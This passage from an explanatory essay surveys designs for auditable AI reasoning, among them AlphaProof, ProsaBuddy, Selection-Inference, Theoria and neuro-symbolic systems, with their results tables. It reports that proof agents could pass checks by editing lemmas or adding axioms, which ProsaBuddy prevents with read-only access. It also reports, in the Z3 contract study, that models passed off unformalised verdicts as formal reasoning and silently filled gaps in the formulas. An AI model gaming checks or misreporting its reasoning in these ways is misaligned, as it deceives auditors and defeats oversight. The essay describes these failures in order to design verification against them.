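Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a better-documented, large-scale example. In 2024, it and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A neural network proposed proof steps and Lean checked them. People had translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, so the result does not show whether a model could have translated them faithfully.

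AlphaProof's developers did use a model to translate practice problems for its training. Mistakes matter much less there because a mistranslation only produces a different exercise, and Lean still rejects any invalid proof of it.

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, list AlphaProof Nexus, Aristotle and AxiomProver among the newer systems of this kind. They note that AxiomProver automatically produced the complete Lean proof for a 2026 mathematics paper.

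Checking a proof with the kernel is not enough if the model can edit the file that contains the theorem. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to write Rocq proofs about whether computer tasks will meet their deadlines. One agent divides a lemma into parts, and other agents prove them. To show that a + c ≤ b + d, for instance, the first agent might propose proving a ≤ b and c ≤ d. Rocq checks that these two parts imply the lemma before the other agents try to prove them.

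Liu and colleagues give agents read-only access to the libraries and audit each finished proof separately, because an agent could get a proof to compile by changing the lemma, weakening a definition or adding an axiom. Inside a proof, agents may use commands that advance it or look something up, but not commands that add axioms or change notation. In effect, the goal test and the premise check run where the agent cannot interfere with them.

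### Applying the rules

Selection-Inference, which Antonia Creswell, Murray Shanahan and Irina Higgins introduced in 2022, uses a language model for both halves of a reasoning step. The model first selects a few of the available facts. Then, given only those facts, it draws a conclusion, which the system adds to the available facts before repeating the process.

The second half doesn't receive the question or the other facts, so it cannot copy a premise from either or work backward from the answer the question suggests. An auditor can see exactly which facts the system supplied for each conclusion, but the model may still draw on something it learned in training.

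Separating selection from inference does not guarantee that the conclusion follows from what was selected. In the delegation example, the selection step might choose R2 and F5 (Dan's delegation to Cy), and the inference step might then conclude that Cy is authorised. An auditor can spot the mistake because the record shows that authorised(dan) was not selected, but the system does not prevent it. Wang and colleagues conclude that Selection-Inference adds structure but does not eliminate made-up content. Replacing the inference step with a kernel would make that step sound, but this requires formal facts and rules.

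Designers can also restrict the first half. Guo and colleagues' method, Graph-Constrained Reasoning, stores known facts as a network of links and prevents the model from writing any path outside it. None of its reasoning paths contained invented links, compared with 33% for an earlier method. With the delegation register as the network, the model could write "Ana to Ben to Cy" or "Dan to Cy" but not "Ana to Cy". The restriction guarantees that the links exist, but the auditor still has to check that a path answers the question, because the path from Dan gives Cy no access.

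Wang and colleagues compared five models directly with a solver, Z3. Each model translated contract clauses into formulas, and Z3 returned a verdict on whether a conclusion followed from the clause, contradicted it, or did neither. They also gave each model the same formulas and asked it for a verdict by running the solver.

| Model | Plain text only | Formulas, judged by the model | Formulas, judged by Z3 |
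|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

For three of the five models, Z3's verdicts scored no higher, or barely higher, than the 48% that always choosing the most common label would have scored.

Wang and colleagues found that the models often had not applied the rules at all, which is a reason not to conclude that they apply rules better than a solver does. The models gave verdicts that disagreed with the solver's and presented them as the result of formal reasoning, a failure the paper calls "scope laundering". They also filled gaps in the formulas with assumptions they never wrote down. This often led to the right answer, because the formulas were incomplete and some of the Z3 code was wrong.

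The higher score comes with a worse record for auditors. When Z3 fails to reach a conclusion because an assumption is missing, an auditor can find the gap and ask a lawyer about it. But if the model silently supplies the assumption, anyone who reads the formulas will misunderstand how the system reached its verdict.

### Checking informal steps: Theoria

Many arguments in science, law and the humanities have no agreed formal version. Theoria, the system that Saldivar and Slivinski built, uses language models to check such arguments, but asks each model a narrow question about one step. It works as follows:

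1. A solver, which is a language model with web search, proposes an answer.
2. A second model rewrites the reasoning as a series of states. Each state lists what the argument has established so far and what it still has to find.
3. Every step between states receives one type of justification: a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem.
4. Separate judges examine the steps according to type, and another judge compares the first state with the problem.
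5. If a judge objects, a filter asks whether the objection is merely pedantic. The system may also add a standard convention of the field as an explicit assumption.
6. If a serious objection remains, the system tries to repair the argument a limited number of times and then declines to certify the answer.

The central rule is that the justification must account for every change between one state and the next. Saldivar and Slivinski write this as

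Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ),

where Δ is the set of changes between the two states and L(eᵢ) is the set of changes that the evidence eᵢ permits. (The full version of L also depends on the type of justification, the earlier state and the problem.)

Suppose an argument goes from ax = 2a to x = 2. This step requires a to be nonzero, which a reader of ordinary prose might not notice. In Theoria, the argument has to establish that a is nonzero before using that fact. If the new state includes this condition without a justification, a judge can reject it as an unexplained change. If the condition is missing, the judge can object that the computation divides by a, which might be 0.

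Errors can still escape in two ways. The format may fail to make an error visible, or a judge may overlook an error that is visible:

P(miss) = P(not visible) + P(visible) × P(judge misses it, given that it is visible).

The format is supposed to reduce the first term. Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that it would help with hidden premises and fabricated citations, but not with arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems, which are as visible in prose as in the format.

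They tested this on 95 machine-generated proofs from 15 fields, each with one deliberate error. The structured judges examined individual steps, while a holistic judge read the whole proof in a single call. Both kinds of judge used GPT-5.5 with web search, so the experiment is close to a direct comparison of separated and undivided checking.

| Error | Caught by structured judges | Caught by holistic judge |
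|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| All errors | 90 of 95 (94.7%) | 79 of 95 (83.2%) |

The structured judges caught 12 errors that the holistic judge missed, and the holistic judge caught one that they missed. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0017). Nine of the 11 additional catches were hidden premises, which a derivation with explicit premises is meant to expose.

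The evidence for the other half of the prediction is weaker. The holistic judge missed only one arithmetic error and one misapplied theorem, so structured checking had almost no room to do better on either kind of error. The structured version also showed the changes between states, used specialised judges and made more calls, so the experiment supports the combination but does not show how much each part contributed. The test also included no errors written specifically to fool these judges.

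### Holistic judges were as accurate on real answers

Saldivar and Slivinski also ran Theoria on 185 expert problems, mostly in mathematics, from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4% (95% confidence interval: 84.5% to 95.4%).

The researchers compared Theoria with simpler methods. Two holistic judges, based on Claude Opus and Codex, gave every answer a confidence score. To match Theoria's coverage, the researchers accepted each judge's 105 highest-scoring answers. In another test, they told Claude Opus to abstain unless it was highly confident.

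| Method | Answers accepted | Matched the key |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 185 | 155 (83.8%) |
| Theoria | 105 | 96 (91.4%) |
| Claude Opus, most confident answers | 105 | 97 (92.4%) |
| Codex, most confident answers | 105 | 98 (93.3%) |
| Claude Opus, told to abstain if unsure | 148 | 134 (90.5%) |
| At least two of Theoria, Opus and Codex | 109 | 102 (93.6%) |

At equal coverage, the holistic judges were about as precise as Theoria, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. When Claude Opus could choose how often to abstain, it accepted 43 more answers than Theoria with about the same precision. On this evidence, someone who only wants reliable answers has little reason to prefer Theoria, the more complicated system.

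Theoria also left many correct answers uncertified. The solver had been right on 58 of the 80 problems that Theoria declined. On 65 graduate-level science questions, the solver answered 59 correctly, but Theoria certified only 34 answers, 33 of them correct. It certified only 7 of 22 answers in organic chemistry, where the reasoning was especially hard to write as a series of justified steps.

Saldivar and Slivinski argue that Theoria and holistic judges complement each other because they make different mistakes. Theoria and Claude Opus both accepted wrong answers on 2 of the 14 problems where at least one of them did. For Theoria and Codex, the overlap was 4 of 11. But the overlap was also 4 of 11 for Claude Opus and Codex, which are both holistic judges, so differences between the models may matter as much as the architecture. The two lists of Theoria's mistakes also differ. This comparison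 has eight problems, the main result has nine, and only six appear in both.

The paper's claim that all 105 certified answers are correct or defensible should also be treated with caution. Four AI judges re-examined the nine mismatches between Theoria's answers and the answer key. They consistently favoured Theoria on two and the answer key on one, while the other six remained ambiguous.

Theoria's clearest advantage is that it records each step, its justification and the judges' verdicts, so an expert can reject one citation without rereading the whole argument. A confidence score of 0.92, by comparison, gives an auditor nothing specific to dispute. Theoria has no kernel, however, so certification means only that the judges found no unresolved serious objection. If the first state miscopies the problem's "at most" as "at least" and its judge doesn't notice, the answer can be wrong even if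 every later step is valid.

### Rating designs for auditability

Guo and colleagues surveyed neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. They used three criteria:

- **Verification** means being able to prove that a system obeys a stated rule.
- **Traceability** means being able to reconstruct the reasoning that led to a decision.
- **Correction** means being able to fix a fault without retraining the whole system.

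Their search covered 2020 to January 2026 and found 195 records. After they removed duplicates, 191 remained, and 150 of those met their conditions. They looked for peer-reviewed primary research that combined neural and symbolic parts, concerned a high-stakes field such as healthcare or finance, and addressed at least one of the three criteria. They excluded papers that offered only procedures, such as policy checklists, or gave too little technical detail.

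They sorted designs into five families:

| Family | How it works | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-to-symbolic pipeline | A network identifies concepts, and a symbolic program reasons from them | Low | High | High |
| Logic-informed network | Logical rules shape the network's training | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Differentiable logic | A logic program reasons from the network's probabilities | Medium | High | Medium |
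| Symbolic system with a neural guide | A network makes suggestions, and a symbolic prover decides | High | High | Low |
| Knowledge-grounded model | A model draws on a network of facts that people can edit | Low | High | High |

The first family has the same weak point as Logic-LM. People can inspect the reasoning, but its input comes from a network that can misread the problem. AlphaGeometry belongs to the fourth family. Its language model suggests extra points and lines, and its symbolic engine tries to complete the proof. Guo and colleagues rate this family low on correction because people cannot easily repair a network that keeps making unhelpful suggestions.

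These ratings come from arguments about the designs, not from tests with auditors. Some seem generous, such as the high traceability rating Guo and colleagues give knowledge-grounded models, since they also warn that such a model can ignore the facts it retrieves. In that case, the trace shows what the system looked up but may not show what determined its answer. The 150 papers also had to address auditing in some way to be included, so the count doesn't show how auditable such systems usually are.

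### Problems that no formal language covers

The strongest practical objection to separation is that end-to-end models now solve problems for which nobody has built a suitable formal language. In the Theoria experiment, the solver alone answered 155 of 185 expert questions correctly, but requiring a checkable justification for every step excluded many of those correct answers. In the contract study, the models' verdicts were more accurate than the formal solver's, partly because the models supplied information that the formulas left out. On this view, a designer who insists on separate parts gives up useful answers to make the rest easier to inspect.

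One reply is that a formal language doesn't have to cover the whole problem. Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, uses a model to score how well a product matches each element of a patent claim. Lean then certifies the calculation that combines these scores into an overall score. Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the numbers entered into it.

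If the model gives a high score to a feature that the product lacks, the certificate will still be valid but the overall figure will be misleading. However, a patent lawyer can concentrate on the scores without checking how the system combined them. The evidence is still thin. Koomullil works for the company behind the system and tested it on an invented patent claim, and several of the paper's other algorithms have only informal proofs.

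A second reply is that people no longer have to build formal languages entirely by hand. Clark and Katz, for example, had a language model help write the profiles that determine how FOL-Proof interprets each kind of test set. Such help is most useful where experts agree on what a definition should mean, as they usually do in mathematics. It is less useful for a contract that requires "reasonable care", because lawyers may disagree about what that means.

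Theoria offers a compromise for arguments of that kind. It doesn't need a formal definition of reasonable care, but it can require the argument to cite a source for the standard it uses and to state any added assumption. Opposing lawyers could then dispute the source or the assumption. They would have no guarantee that the reasoning was valid, and the results on expert problems give no reason to expect more accurate answers than a good holistic judge would give.

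The objection is much weaker when an organisation already decides by explicit rules. A model may help translate the delegation policy or find a derivation, but once the company has approved R1 and R2, a small program can decide whether Cy is authorised. Asking a model to make the whole decision would add a source of error without covering any problem the rules leave out.
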